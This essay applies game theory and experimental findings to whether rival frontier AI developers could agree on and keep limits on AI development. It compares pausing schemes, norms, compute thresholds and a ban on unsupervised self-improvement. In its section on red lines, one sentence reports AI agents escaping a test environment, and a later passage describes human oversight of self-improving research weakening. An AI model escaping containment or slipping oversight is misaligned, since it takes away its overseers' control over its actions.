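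The payoffs don't explain why Charness's results differed so much from those of Clark and colleagues. When Charness repeated the experiment with Clark and colleagues' payoffs, 84 percent of pairs cooperated. The difference may have come from using written messages, letting only one player send them, or recruiting different students. Talk can overcome Aumann's objection, but it is hard to predict when.

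The timing of the message also matters. When senders chose first and wrote their message afterwards, two of the six groups nearly always cooperated, two soon stopped, and two remained mixed. A company that has already paid for its next training run is in a similar position to those senders. Its promise to hold back would probably be more convincing if made before it committed the money.

Whether one or both players should speak depends on the problem. When players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, it works well for only one to announce a choice. Crawford reports that they coordinated only 55 percent of the time when both announced at once. When players needed to reassure each other, it was better for both to speak. Developers need to choose a limit and also to reassure each other, so one company could propose a limit and all of them could then say whether they would keep to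 it.

An outsider could also make the proposal. In another experiment in Crawford's survey, a public suggestion that was efficient and treated the players equally raised coordination from 40 to 98 percent. With an unfair suggestion, the rate was 16 percent.

### What can a public declaration change?

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories warned that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. Because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing progress deliberately.

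John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the statement because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He also wanted companies to start designing these mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

Schulman's argument addresses a developer's suspicion that its rivals are optimistic about the risk. When senior people at several companies sign the same public statement, each company can see that its rivals have similar worries and knows that they can see its own.

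Even with common knowledge that coordination may be necessary, no one knows what the others will do. The signatories promised nothing and named no limit or date, and most of them probably don't decide how fast their companies move. Their request was also open to misunderstanding. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported that employees wanted tools to slow AI if needed. But ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that they had urged the government to slow it down.

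Aumann's objection applies here too, because people at a company that intended to race might also want its rivals to slow down. But tools for pacing the whole industry would restrict their own company as well, so supporting those tools is more informative about their intentions than telling others to stop.

### Pledges that take effect only if others sign

An assurance contract is a pledge that binds its signatories only if enough others sign. Some crowdfunding sites use the same principle and charge backers only if a project reaches its target.

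Suppose the two developers are racing and getting 4 each. They can sign a contract to hold back, which takes effect only if both sign.

| | The rival signs | The rival refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Sign** | 10 | 4 |
| **Refuse** | 4 | 4 |

A developer can't lose by signing the contract, so it no longer needs to be 57 percent confident that its rival will hold back. The same is true with five developers if the contract requires all five signatures. Without a contract, each developer would need to be about 87 percent confident in each rival.

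A binding contract would work even in the prisoner's dilemma where a developer gets 11 by racing alone. A developer that refused to sign would cancel the contract for everyone, so it couldn't race while its rival was bound. But if nobody could enforce the contract, each developer would gain 1 by breaking it. In the stag hunt, an unenforceable pledge might be enough, because nobody gains by breaking it while the others keep it. But a developer that intended to race could still sign to encourage the others to slow down, so the signatures might not reassure anyone.

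Requiring every signature also gives each developer a veto, so a single optimist could prevent the agreement from taking effect. A lower requirement removes the veto but leaves the signatories exposed to anyone who doesn't sign. If one developer racing is enough to spoil the outcome for everybody, an agreement signed by four developers out of five achieves nothing.

### Pausing when a model fails a test

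A pledge can also depend on evidence of danger. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a plan with five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to develop biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research.
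3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause similar work.
4. The developer, perhaps with outside help, investigates the failure and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once it meets a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the threshold that triggered the pause.

They describe four versions of the plan.

| Version | Who checks compliance | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
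| Voluntary pausing | nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | easiest to start | other incentives may outweigh public pressure |
| Pausing agreement | the developers, with contractual penalties | a binding commitment | a developer could pay the penalty and continue |
| Mutual auditor | one auditor working for all the developers | consistent, independent tests | developers may not want to give one auditor so much power |
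| Legal requirement | a regulator that can impose fines | doesn't depend on developers agreeing | needs new laws or regulations |

Alaga and Schuett consider the mutual auditor particularly promising because it could be effective and acceptable to developers. They rank voluntary pausing last, though they recommend public pressure until something stronger is available. They warn that agreements between developers could raise antitrust problems.

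Under the plan, a developer has less to lose by admitting that its model is dangerous. If the developer paused alone, its rivals could overtake it, but the plan requires them to pause similar work too. A failed test also gives everyone a definite moment to act, even if nobody knows exactly where the danger begins.

But Alaga and Schuett leave open which results should trigger a pause, which models count as similar, and when it is safe to resume. Developers that run their own tests could also design tests that their models will pass. If several auditors are involved, a developer that is behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up.

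### Can one company lead the others?

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a company can start a "Race to the Top" by adopting a responsible practice before its rivals do. When a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

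Unlike a focal point, this kind of pressure changes the payoffs. Suppose that a developer holding back alone attracts staff and customers worth 2 from its racing rival. Holding back alone then pays 2 instead of 0, and racing alone pays 5 instead of 7. To choose holding back, each developer now needs to be only 29 percent confident that the other will do the same, down from 57 percent. If racing alone had originally paid 11, the game would have been a prisoner's dilemma, and the same change would reduce that payoff to 9 and turn the game into a stag hunt.

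Amodei's evidence is his own experience of recruiting, and a rival interested in a practice won't necessarily adopt it. Slowing down may also be harder to spread this way than other safety practices. If it leaves a company with a less capable model, customers and job candidates may prefer its rivals.

He also acknowledges that a company has more influence over the others if it is in the lead, but that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. Anthropic began taking some steps towards pacing on its own in the autumn of 2026.

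### When is slowing down first worthwhile?

A company that slows down first gives its rivals an action to observe as well as a promise. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* describes an experiment in which some players could send messages and others could see what their opponents had done in the previous round. Both groups cooperated more than players who had no information about their opponents. Whether messages or observation worked better depended on the game.

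Suppose the two developers play their stag hunt repeatedly, and both are racing. If A holds back for one round while B continues to race, A loses 4. If B then holds back too, A gains 6 in every later round. When *N* rounds remain after the first, A should hold back first if the probability that B will follow is greater than 4/(6*N*).

| Rounds remaining | Chance of B following that A needs |
|---|---|
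| 1 | 67% |
| 3 | 22% |
| 10 | 7% |

This assumes that A can return to racing without lasting harm if B doesn't follow. If A could never catch up after falling behind for one round, the risk would be much greater.

Holding back can also be more credible than a promise. If A intends to race, it loses nothing by making a false promise and gains an extra 3 if B believes it. If A instead holds back for a round to deceive B, it loses 4 and gains an extra 3 for each round it races while B holds back. This deception benefits A only if B takes at least two rounds to respond, so B has good reason to take A's restraint seriously when it can detect a breach quickly. A pause is much weaker evidence if A gives up almost nothing, perhaps because it had no training run planned.

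However, a rival's first response to restraint can be misleading. In the example from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader that slows down loses slightly if its rival never follows. The rival races until it catches up, whether or not it intends to slow down afterwards, so until then the leader can't tell whether its restraint has worked.

A slowdown may also have nothing to do with cooperation. In the same model, if the danger is high enough, a leader gains from pacing briefly even against a rival that always races, because the time without risk is worth more than the part of its lead it gives up. Like the pause of a confident leader in the model by Roussel and colleagues, this doesn't show that the leader would keep holding back once its rival had caught up.

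A precaution that makes sense only if others join in is more informative. In one calculation by Gan, a lab acting alone accepts a month's delay only if it reduces the hazard by at least 8.3 percent. Under a common rule, a reduction of about 0.25 percent would be enough. So a lab that accepts a month's delay alone for a 1 percent reduction probably expects others to follow or cares about more than its own profit.

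A developer unsure of its rivals could slow down for a fixed period and announce in advance what they would have to do for it to extend the slowdown. But it will give up progress without getting restraint in return if its rivals can't see the slowdown, or if they would still rather race even if they were confident the slowdown would continue.

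## What keeps a norm in place when nobody enforces it?

A norm of restraint lasts only if rivals who have started to hold back keep doing so as new models, managers and competitors arrive. The definitions of a convention and a social norm help explain when they will, because each lists what enough people must believe and want for the practice to continue.

### What conventions and norms depend on

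The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives David Lewis's 1969 definition of a convention. A regular way of acting in a recurring situation is a convention if the following are true and are common knowledge:

1. Everyone conforms to it.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
4. Everyone prefers that everyone conform, as long as at least all but one do.
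5. Some alternative exists that everyone would prefer everyone to follow, as long as at least all but one did.

Lewis's final version allows occasional exceptions.

Joint restraint can meet these conditions in the developers' stag hunt, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where each developer would rather race while the other holds back. The alternative that Lewis requires would have to be a different limit that could have worked instead. Racing doesn't count, because a racing developer would rather its rival held back. The philosopher Seumas Miller uses the stag hunt to argue that Lewis was wrong to require an alternative at all.

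Bicchieri's conditions for a social norm, in *The Rules We Live By*, apply where people's interests partly conflict, so following the rule may require a sacrifice. Enough members of the group must know the rule and which situations it covers, and hold the two beliefs about what others do and expect. For some people, others' expectations are reason enough to comply, while some must also think they might be punished.

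Any of these conditions can fail:

| What the norm needs | How it could fail among AI developers |
|---|---|
| Developers know which cases the rule covers | One argues that its new system is not the kind the limit was meant for |
| They believe that enough others comply | A breach becomes public, or they start to suspect one |
| They believe that others think they should comply | Rivals, staff and the public stop objecting to breaches |
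| Given those beliefs, they prefer to comply | The gain from racing alone outgrows the sense of obligation |

People can also avoid a norm without breaking it. Bicchieri cites a study of the Ik, a group of starving hunter-gatherers who felt bound to share food and return favours. They hunted alone and in secret so nobody could ask for a share, and mended their roofs at night so nobody could offer help. A developer could similarly divide a project into parts that each stay under a limit.

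A norm may also survive after people stop following it. Bicchieri suggests that norms about private conduct may last longer than others because nobody sees the breaches, but that they may decay very quickly once people learn how common breaches are. Better monitoring could therefore destroy a norm that many developers were already breaking in secret. But by Bicchieri's definition, a norm that people have stopped following only because they lost confidence in each other still exists as long as enough people would follow it if they believed that others would.

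### How repetition makes restraint pay

Restraint can be self-enforcing even in a prisoner's dilemma if the developers face the same choice repeatedly. In an earlier example, the risk of disaster was 10 percent if one developer raced and 20 percent if both did. The average payoffs were 12.6 for racing alone (*T*), 10 for joint restraint (*R*), 4.8 for joint racing (*P*) and 1.8 for holding back while the other raced. In a single round, each developer does better on average by racing, whatever the other does.

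Now suppose that the game continues indefinitely and that a developer values a payoff in the next round at *δ* times the same payoff today, where *δ* is between 0 and 1. Both use a grim trigger, so any breach starts a permanent race. Holding back in every round is worth

*R* + *δR* + *δ*²*R* + … = *R*/(1 − *δ*).

A developer that races gets *T* once and *P* in every later round, which is worth *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*). Restraint is at least as good when

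*R*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *δ* and rearranging gives

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

The bound here is 2.6/7.8, or 1/3, where the numerator is what a developer gains by cheating once. This assumes that a disaster wipes out only one round's payoffs. If it ended the game for good, a developer would risk losing more by racing, and the bound would fall to about 0.30.

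If a breach goes undetected for four rounds, the cheater collects *T* four times before its rival responds. The condition becomes *δ*⁴ ≥ 1/3, so *δ* must be at least 0.76. Slow detection threatens restraint here for the same reason as in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

The weight on the next round, *δ*, has to include the chance that there is no next round, such as because one developer wins the race outright or a government takes over the industry. Suppose a developer discounts the next round by 5 percent and puts the probability that the race ends before then at *h*. Then *δ* = 0.95(1 − *h*). If rivals see a breach at once, restraint can last for any *h* up to about 65 percent. If they take four rounds to see it, the limit is about 20 percent.

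A known final round is worse still. Nobody can retaliate after it, so both developers race in that round. Since they will race then whatever happens, racing in the round before brings no extra retaliation, so they race in that round too, and so on back to the start. This unravelling doesn't occur in a stag hunt, because holding back is the best reply to restraint even in the last round.

Developers still need to trust each other in a repeated game, because both racing forever is also an equilibrium. Suppose *δ* is 0.5 and A must choose between the grim trigger and always racing. If B uses the grim trigger, A gets 20 by doing the same and 17.4 by racing. If B always races, A gets 6.6 with the grim trigger and 9.6 by racing. A therefore needs to be at least 3/(2.6 + 3), or about 54 percent, confident that B will use the grim trigger. Repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag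 hunt, which a focal point can help to solve.

| *δ* | Confidence needed if a breach is seen at once | Confidence needed if it takes four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | no amount is enough | no amount is enough |
| 0.5 | 54% | no amount is enough |
| 0.8 | 14% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 6% | 29% |
| 0.95 | 3% | 13% |

### Do people cooperate when the formula allows it?

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, tested the condition with 266 students. Each student played between 23 and 77 repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with a new randomly chosen partner for each. After every round, the game had a fixed chance of continuing, which served as *δ*. Defecting alone earned 50 points, joint defection earned 25, and cooperating alone earned 12. The reward for joint cooperation varied. The table shows how often players cooperated in the first round of a game.

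| Points for joint cooperation | Lowest *δ* that allows cooperation | Cooperation when *δ* was 0.5 | Cooperation when *δ* was 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | 10% | 26% |
| 40 | 0.40 | 19% | 61% |
| 48 | 0.08 | 39% | 85% |

When *δ* was too low to support cooperation, players learned to defect. Cooperation fell from 29 percent in games that began within the first ten rounds of a session to 5.5 percent after about 110 rounds. When *δ* was high enough, average cooperation rose only from 39 to 50 percent. It rose from 47 to 71 percent where players needed less than 50 percent confidence in their partner, but fell from 31 to 22 percent where they needed more.

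*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) found the same pattern across laboratories, using pooled data from 15 papers with 2,415 subjects. In the first round of their seventh game, 14 percent of subjects cooperated when cooperation was not an equilibrium, and 49 percent did when it was. The formula is therefore a minimum requirement, and a norm that barely meets it will probably fail.

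The pooled evidence also supports the argument about endings. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared games that might end after any round with games of the same expected length that had a known end, and players cooperated more when the end was uncertain. Cooperation typically seems to collapse in the final rounds of games with a known end.

AI developers have one advantage over most of these students because they face the same rivals each time. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe an experiment by John Duffy and Jack Ochs in which cooperation grew with experience among players who kept the same partner, but not among those who changed partners.

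### Is retaliation a form of enforcement?

Whether a norm needs a threat of punishment, such as a grim trigger, depends on the game. In a stag hunt, a developer that abandons joint restraint already loses by doing so, so nobody needs to punish it. Where a norm runs against people's immediate interests, Young (2015), in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, says that the norm relies on the prospect of disapproval, ostracism or lost status.

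In a prisoner's dilemma, then, "without enforcement" can only mean without an outside authority, such as a court or regulator. Somebody still has to respond to a breach, and this might happen in two ways.

A developer that breaks the norm may lose the support of colleagues and outsiders. Lewis expected people who break a convention to meet with reproach and distrust, because others can see that they are acting against their own preferences as well as everyone else's. If a developer that raced alone lost staff and customers worth 2, it would get 10.6 instead of 12.6, and the lowest *δ* that supports restraint would fall from 0.33 to 0.10. If the loss were more than 2.6, racing alone would leave the developer worse off than restraint even in a single round.

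Rivals may also punish a breach by going back to racing. This threat is credible, but carrying it out harms more than the offender. In the example, it lowers the punisher's payoff by 5.2 per round and raises the risk of disaster from zero to 20 percent. With more than two developers, it also hurts those that kept the norm. A regulator could fine only the offender, and could settle disputes about whether a breach took place.

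Because joint racing is so costly, the developers might agree to forgive a breach and start again. If each expects this, the threat of a race no longer deters anyone. The economist Robert Sugden describes a convention that avoids this problem, in which the offender accepts punishment by cooperating while the other player defects. Applied to AI, a developer that broke the limit would then keep to it while its rival exceeded it. The rival would get 12.6 instead of 10 in that round, so it would have no reason to forgive early. If the punishment lasts one round and starts again whenever the offender refuses it, this arrangement is self-enforcing under the example's payoffs when *δ* is at least 0.37. It is also safer than a joint race because only one developer exceeds the limit at a time.

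### When nobody is sure whether a breach occurred

Developers may disagree about what a limit means, or misread a rival's new product as a breach. Suppose each round has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. Under a grim trigger, where one apparent breach ends restraint for good, restraint has a 60 percent chance of lasting ten rounds and a 36 percent chance of lasting twenty. If the developers instead race for one round after each false alarm and then return to restraint, they spend only about one round in 21 racing.

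Short punishments can still deter cheating. If a rival responds in the next round, the cheater gains 2.6 at once and then loses 5.2 in a single round of joint racing, which is enough to deter cheating if *δ* is at least 0.5. With a delay of four rounds and a *δ* of 0.95, it takes three rounds of racing to cancel the gain.

In practice, people tend to be forgiving. Tit-for-tat was the most common cooperative strategy that Dal Bó and Fréchette identified among the experienced players in the 2011 experiment. A tit-for-tat player starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move, so they resume cooperating as soon as the partner does. Players also cooperated more when they had better information. In an experiment by Masaki Aoyagi and Fréchette, they received only an imperfect public signal of what had happened, and cooperation rose with the signal's accuracy.

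### Which norms survive random mistakes?

Skyrms's hunters eventually spent nearly all their time hunting hare, because stag hunting was easier to upset than to restore. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, proved a general result of this kind for players who see only some of what others have done in the past and choose the best reply to it, but occasionally make mistakes. When mistakes are very rare, one equilibrium, which Young calls stochastically stable, typically prevails almost all the time in the long run. Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, also found that continual mistakes drastically reduce the number of equilibria that last.

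In a stag hunt, the equilibrium that lasts is normally the risk-dominant one, even if everyone would be better off in the other. Suppose five developers play the stag hunt that requires 57 percent confidence. In each round, every developer makes the best reply to what the other four did in the previous round, but has a 5 percent chance of doing the opposite.

If all five developers are holding back and one lapses, each of the others still sees three of its four rivals holding back, so restraint recovers. If two lapse in the same round, each of the remaining three sees only two of its four rivals holding back, and a race normally follows. That happens about once every 45 rounds. The race normally ends only when four developers hold back by mistake in the same round, which takes tens of thousands of rounds on average.

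If the payoff for racing alone were 5 instead of 7, the confidence needed would fall from 57 to 44 percent and these waiting times would reverse. Restraint would last for tens of thousands of rounds and a race for about 45. A modest change in payoffs can therefore determine whether a norm is fragile or very durable.

The result has limits. According to *Coalitional stochastic stability*, switches between equilibria can take an extremely long time, and any stable state can be the one that survives if the right kinds of mistakes are more likely. The models also assume that people don't plan ahead. Young considers this reasonable for large populations, but says that a prominent member of a small, close-knit group may be able to lead it to a new norm quite quickly. The chief executives of five companies could call each other after two lapses instead of drifting into a race. Young adds that prominent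 people also have a lot to lose if they try to change a norm and fail.

### Why norms collapse suddenly

Young observes that norms often persist for long periods despite changing circumstances and then disappear quickly. Foot binding was a norm in China for centuries, then almost vanished within a generation. A number can persist in the same way. After American law changed in the early 1960s, people could retire at any age from 62 to 65 with about the same expected benefits, but retirements still peaked at 65 well into the 1990s.

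Norms can change suddenly because each person who abandons a norm gives others more reason to do the same. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, looked for the point at which enough people have switched for the rest to follow. They recruited 194 people and divided them into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the computer paired group members at random and showed both the same picture of a face. Both players earned money if they gave the face the same name and lost money if they didn't.

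Every group soon settled on a name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different one. In the five groups where confederates made up at least 15 but less than 25 percent of the group, an average of only 6 percent of the other members were using the new name by the end. In the other five, where the share was between 25 and 31 percent, most members adopted it. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate determined whether the new name caught on.

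A quarter can be enough because people rely on a limited memory. A player should switch only if more than half of their partners are likely to use the new name, and they judge this from the encounters they remember. A model in which players remember about 12 encounters fitted the results well. If a quarter of the group uses the new name, about 1.4 percent of these 12-encounter memories will by chance contain it more than half the time, compared with 0.07 percent if 15 percent use it. Each person who switches then makes the new name more common for everyone else.

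Centola and colleagues warn that 25 percent isn't a universal threshold. Applying it directly to AI would be a mistake, because there are few developers and they can see roughly how many others are complying. The two names in the experiment were also equally good, whereas racing and holding back have different payoffs. But in AI too, a small, committed minority can overturn a practice that looks secure, and there may be little warning.

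### Newcomers and a growing prize

Like these confederates, a newcomer that always races never returns to the norm. If one such newcomer joins the five developers in the earlier example, restraint still breaks down about once every 45 rounds, since the others can tolerate one racer and one lapse. If a second joins, a single lapse starts a race, which happens after about four rounds on average. Admitting one defector without trouble is therefore poor evidence that a norm can withstand another.

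Newcomers may also have less to gain from restraint. If a limit leaves a new company far behind, so that joint restraint is worth 6 to it instead of 10, the lowest *δ* at which it would hold back rises from 0.33 to 0.85. A newcomer that played no part in setting the limit may not accept that others are entitled to expect it to comply.

A growing prize for the winner raises *T*, the payoff from racing alone. If *δ* is 0.8 and rivals see a breach at once, *T* can rise from 12.6 to 30.8 before restraint stops being self-enforcing. If they take four rounds to see it, *T* can rise only to 13.6. Developers might go on holding back as *T* approached its limit, so nobody could tell from their record of compliance how close the norm was to failing. If developers could predict when *T* would pass the limit, the norm might fail earlier, for the same reason that cooperation unravels from a known final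 round.

### A checklist

A norm of restraint is likely to last without an outside authority if most of the following are true. Detection and the length of the race matter less if a developer wouldn't benefit from racing alone even in a single round.

- Nobody gains by breaking the norm, once the others' response is taken into account. Cooperation fell to 5.5 percent when this condition failed in Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment.
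- Developers need well under 50 percent confidence in each other. Cooperation grew with experience only in games of this kind, and Young's result implies that such norms also survive mistakes better.
- Each developer believes that the others are complying and that they expect it to comply. Bicchieri's definition requires both beliefs.
- Everyone knows which systems and activities the limit covers. The Ik avoided their obligations by staying out of situations where the norm applied.
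- Rivals can detect a breach quickly. A delay of four rounds raises the lowest workable *δ* from 0.33 to 0.76.
- The race has no known end and is unlikely to finish soon. A high chance of ending lowers *δ*, and cooperation tends to collapse before a known final round.
- Punishment is limited, and developers can return to restraint afterwards. With a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in each round, a grim trigger has only a 36 percent chance of lasting twenty rounds.
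- Newcomers join the norm, or too few stay outside to tip the rest. In Centola and colleagues' experiment, one extra person was sometimes enough.
- The payoff from racing alone doesn't outgrow the value of joint restraint. With slow detection, a rise from 12.6 to 13.6 is enough to break the norm in the example.

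## What would make a limit on AI one that rivals can converge on?

Rivals who want to jointly restrain AI development must have the same limit in mind, and each must be able to expect the others to keep to it. The games and experiments described so far imply most of the properties such a limit should have.

The limit has to stand out, since a map with three similar houses doesn't help two parachutists who can't communicate decide where to meet. It should also have few adjustable details. Suppose that each detail has one obvious setting, which a developer will pick with 80 percent probability. If the limit has one detail, two developers choosing independently will both pick the obvious setting 64 percent of the time. If it has five, they will both pick the obvious setting for all of them only 11 percent of the time (0.64⁵). Developers can settle the details by talking, but each detail also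 gives them a way to argue later that the limit doesn't cover their new system.

A limit is easier to hold if it marks a clear break than if it is one number on a smooth scale. If a developer exceeds such a number by 5 percent, its rivals are unlikely to restart a dangerous race over so small a breach, and the developer knows this. Ten such increases, each measured from the last, raise the limit by 63 percent.

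Rivals need to see a breach quickly, because slow detection can turn a coordination problem into a prisoner's dilemma. The limit also has to remove enough of the danger without being too strict. In the developers' stag hunt, joint restraint is worth 10 and racing alone is worth 7. If the limit left most of the danger in place, joint restraint might be worth only 6, and each developer would then gain by racing alone. A limit that cost them most of their income could have the same effect. Finally, the limit should not plainly favour one developer, since a ten-cent difference between players' payoffs was enough to undermine a focal point in the laboratory.

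### Why "none" is easier to hold than "some"

Schelling used the example of poison gas to show how armies can settle on a limit without discussing it. "No gas" is a single rule, whereas "some gas" could mean gas only against soldiers, only in defence or only after a warning, and each army would have to guess which version the other had in mind. A complete ban also makes breaches easy to recognize, since any use is a breach.

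A limit partway along a scale can still hold if people commit to it in advance. The blogger Scott Alexander argues this in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) with an example in which someone offers Gandhi money to take a pill that makes him slightly more willing to commit murder. One pill seems harmless, but after taking it he will have fewer qualms about a second. Gandhi can protect himself by deciding how many pills he will take before he starts. The number may be arbitrary, but once he has committed to it, he has a reason to stop there, because if he passes it he can't expect to stop anywhere else. AI developers face a similar problem if the revenue from each new model makes the next one harder to give up.

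A complete halt to AI development is as simple a limit as "no gas". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, wants governments to agree to pause all research on smarter-than-human AI, a goal often shortened to "shut it all down". Some supporters of the slogan argue that it is a focal point and that conditional versions are not. A promise to shut down AI if a model shows signs of deception leaves open what counts as deception, who looks for it and how much is enough. People who would lose from a shutdown can try to get each of these questions settled in their own favour. A ban on training above a certain amount of computing power has the same problem until one number becomes well known.

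The argument for simplicity is strongest for the general public, because a message has to be short to survive being passed between millions of people. But a handful of companies could read a long contract and agree on its definitions. Simplicity matters more to them if antitrust law keeps them from talking freely, or if they rely on public pressure to deter breaches.

### When the obvious limit is the wrong one

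A limit can be easy to converge on and still do little good. Schelling thought "no gas" prevailed because it was simple, though he accepted that some of the more complicated rules about gas might have made sense. Focal points can also help people coordinate on racing as easily as on restraint. "We must beat China" is a conspicuous idea, and the more Americans act on it, the more reason China has to race.

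A poorly chosen limit may also be hard to replace. Americans kept retiring at 65 long after the law had stopped favouring that age, and developers might likewise keep to a familiar number after it had stopped reflecting the danger. If universal compliance made them and the public feel safe, they might put less effort into finding a better limit.

Nobody can simply design a focal point, either. People usually start coordinating around an idea that has already spread, so the likeliest candidates are limits that companies, campaigners and lawmakers already discuss. Four of them compare as follows:

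| Limit | Stands out, with few details | Break or slope | Can rivals observe it? | Tracks the danger | Even-handed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete halt | Yes, though someone must define what stops and when it ends | Break | Partly, since secret research could continue | Stops dangerous and harmless work alike | Preserves the current leader's advantage |
| Qualitative red lines | Yes in words, less so in definitions | Break | Often only after a breach | Well, if the tests work | Mostly |
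| Training compute of 10^25 or 10^26 operations | Yes, because laws already use these numbers | Slope with a round number on it | Yes, for an auditor with access to records | Poorly, and less well every year | Favours efficient developers |
| No self-improvement without human oversight | Yes in words, but "oversight" is vague | Slope | Only from inside the company | Well | Costs most for those that have automated most |

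A complete halt does best on the properties that make a limit easy to find. Its main weakness is how much developers would have to give up. They could go on selling existing models, but if a halt made joint restraint worth less to a developer than racing while the others held back, publicity would not make the halt self-enforcing. A halt also needs an agreed ending, and a developer that expected it to end soon might spend the time preparing to race.

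A qualitative red line bans a kind of behaviour, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. People with very different interests can agree on such a ban, but someone has to decide whether a model's answer to a biology question counts as help. A developer can also cross a red line by accident. A rule that no AI agent may break into outside computers would have failed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment. Rivals would then have had to decide whether to treat an accident as a breach. That question would come up less often with a limit on what developers choose to train.

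The ban on unsupervised self-improvement comes closest to what the companies say they fear. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the companies' debate, describes OpenAI as sharing this aim. But AI can take over research gradually, and oversight can weaken until a person is approving changes without understanding them.

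Outsiders would also struggle to see a breach. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates computing power. These measures could make the ban more specific, but they require access to the company's internal systems. METR, which evaluates frontier models, had such access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. The same evidence that would reassure a rival may help it catch up. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to accept evaluators working inside their companies, who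 could report whether a developer was complying without revealing its methods.

### How much would a compute threshold rule out?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10^26 operations to identify frontier models, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25. Developers may exceed these thresholds if they accept extra duties. Still, the laws have made these two round numbers more familiar than any others on a continuous scale, so developers looking for a ceiling might well choose one of them.

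A ceiling of 10^26 operations would now exclude few of the models that worry people. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than that, and many had used far less. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kaplan gave the same information that day. The disclosure doesn't cover every Claude model, and it concerns individual training runs rather than all the computing power Anthropic used for research. But Kaplan thinks a developer with no limit on its internal research might stay at the frontier indefinitely without any run above 10^26.

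Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of how long the compute needed for a given performance takes to halve: eight months, six months and seven and a half months. A tenfold reduction requires about 3.3 halvings, so a result that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in roughly 20 to 27 months. Anthropic has called since June 2026 for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. On these estimates, in about two years that threshold would allow models as capable as a 10^26 threshold allows now. Lawmakers could halve the threshold every six to eight months, but rivals would find it harder to converge on a number that keeps changing.

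Much of the saving comes from better training data, which a count of operations doesn't measure. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using published methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of 10^26, so the proportions may differ for frontier models.

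A different kind of compute limit would cover all the compute a company uses to improve capabilities, including for experiments. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, say that such a rule should slow progress substantially, still work when companies relabel their activities, and be simple enough for experts to agree on what it covers. They point out that counting all of a company's work would meet all three requirements, but they propose a more complicated definition so that companies can use the remaining compute for safety research and for giving outsiders access to their models. The simplest limit would be easier to maintain, but it would restrict work that makes restraint more attractive.

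### A limit based on how well a model predicts text

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity (Pachocki, 2026). In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, across a vast amount of text. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers and actions, comes afterwards and helps turn the model into a useful assistant or agent.

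Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees "I really like", and the evaluator looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". The evaluator does this for every token, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. For *N* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_N,

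loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N)/*N*.

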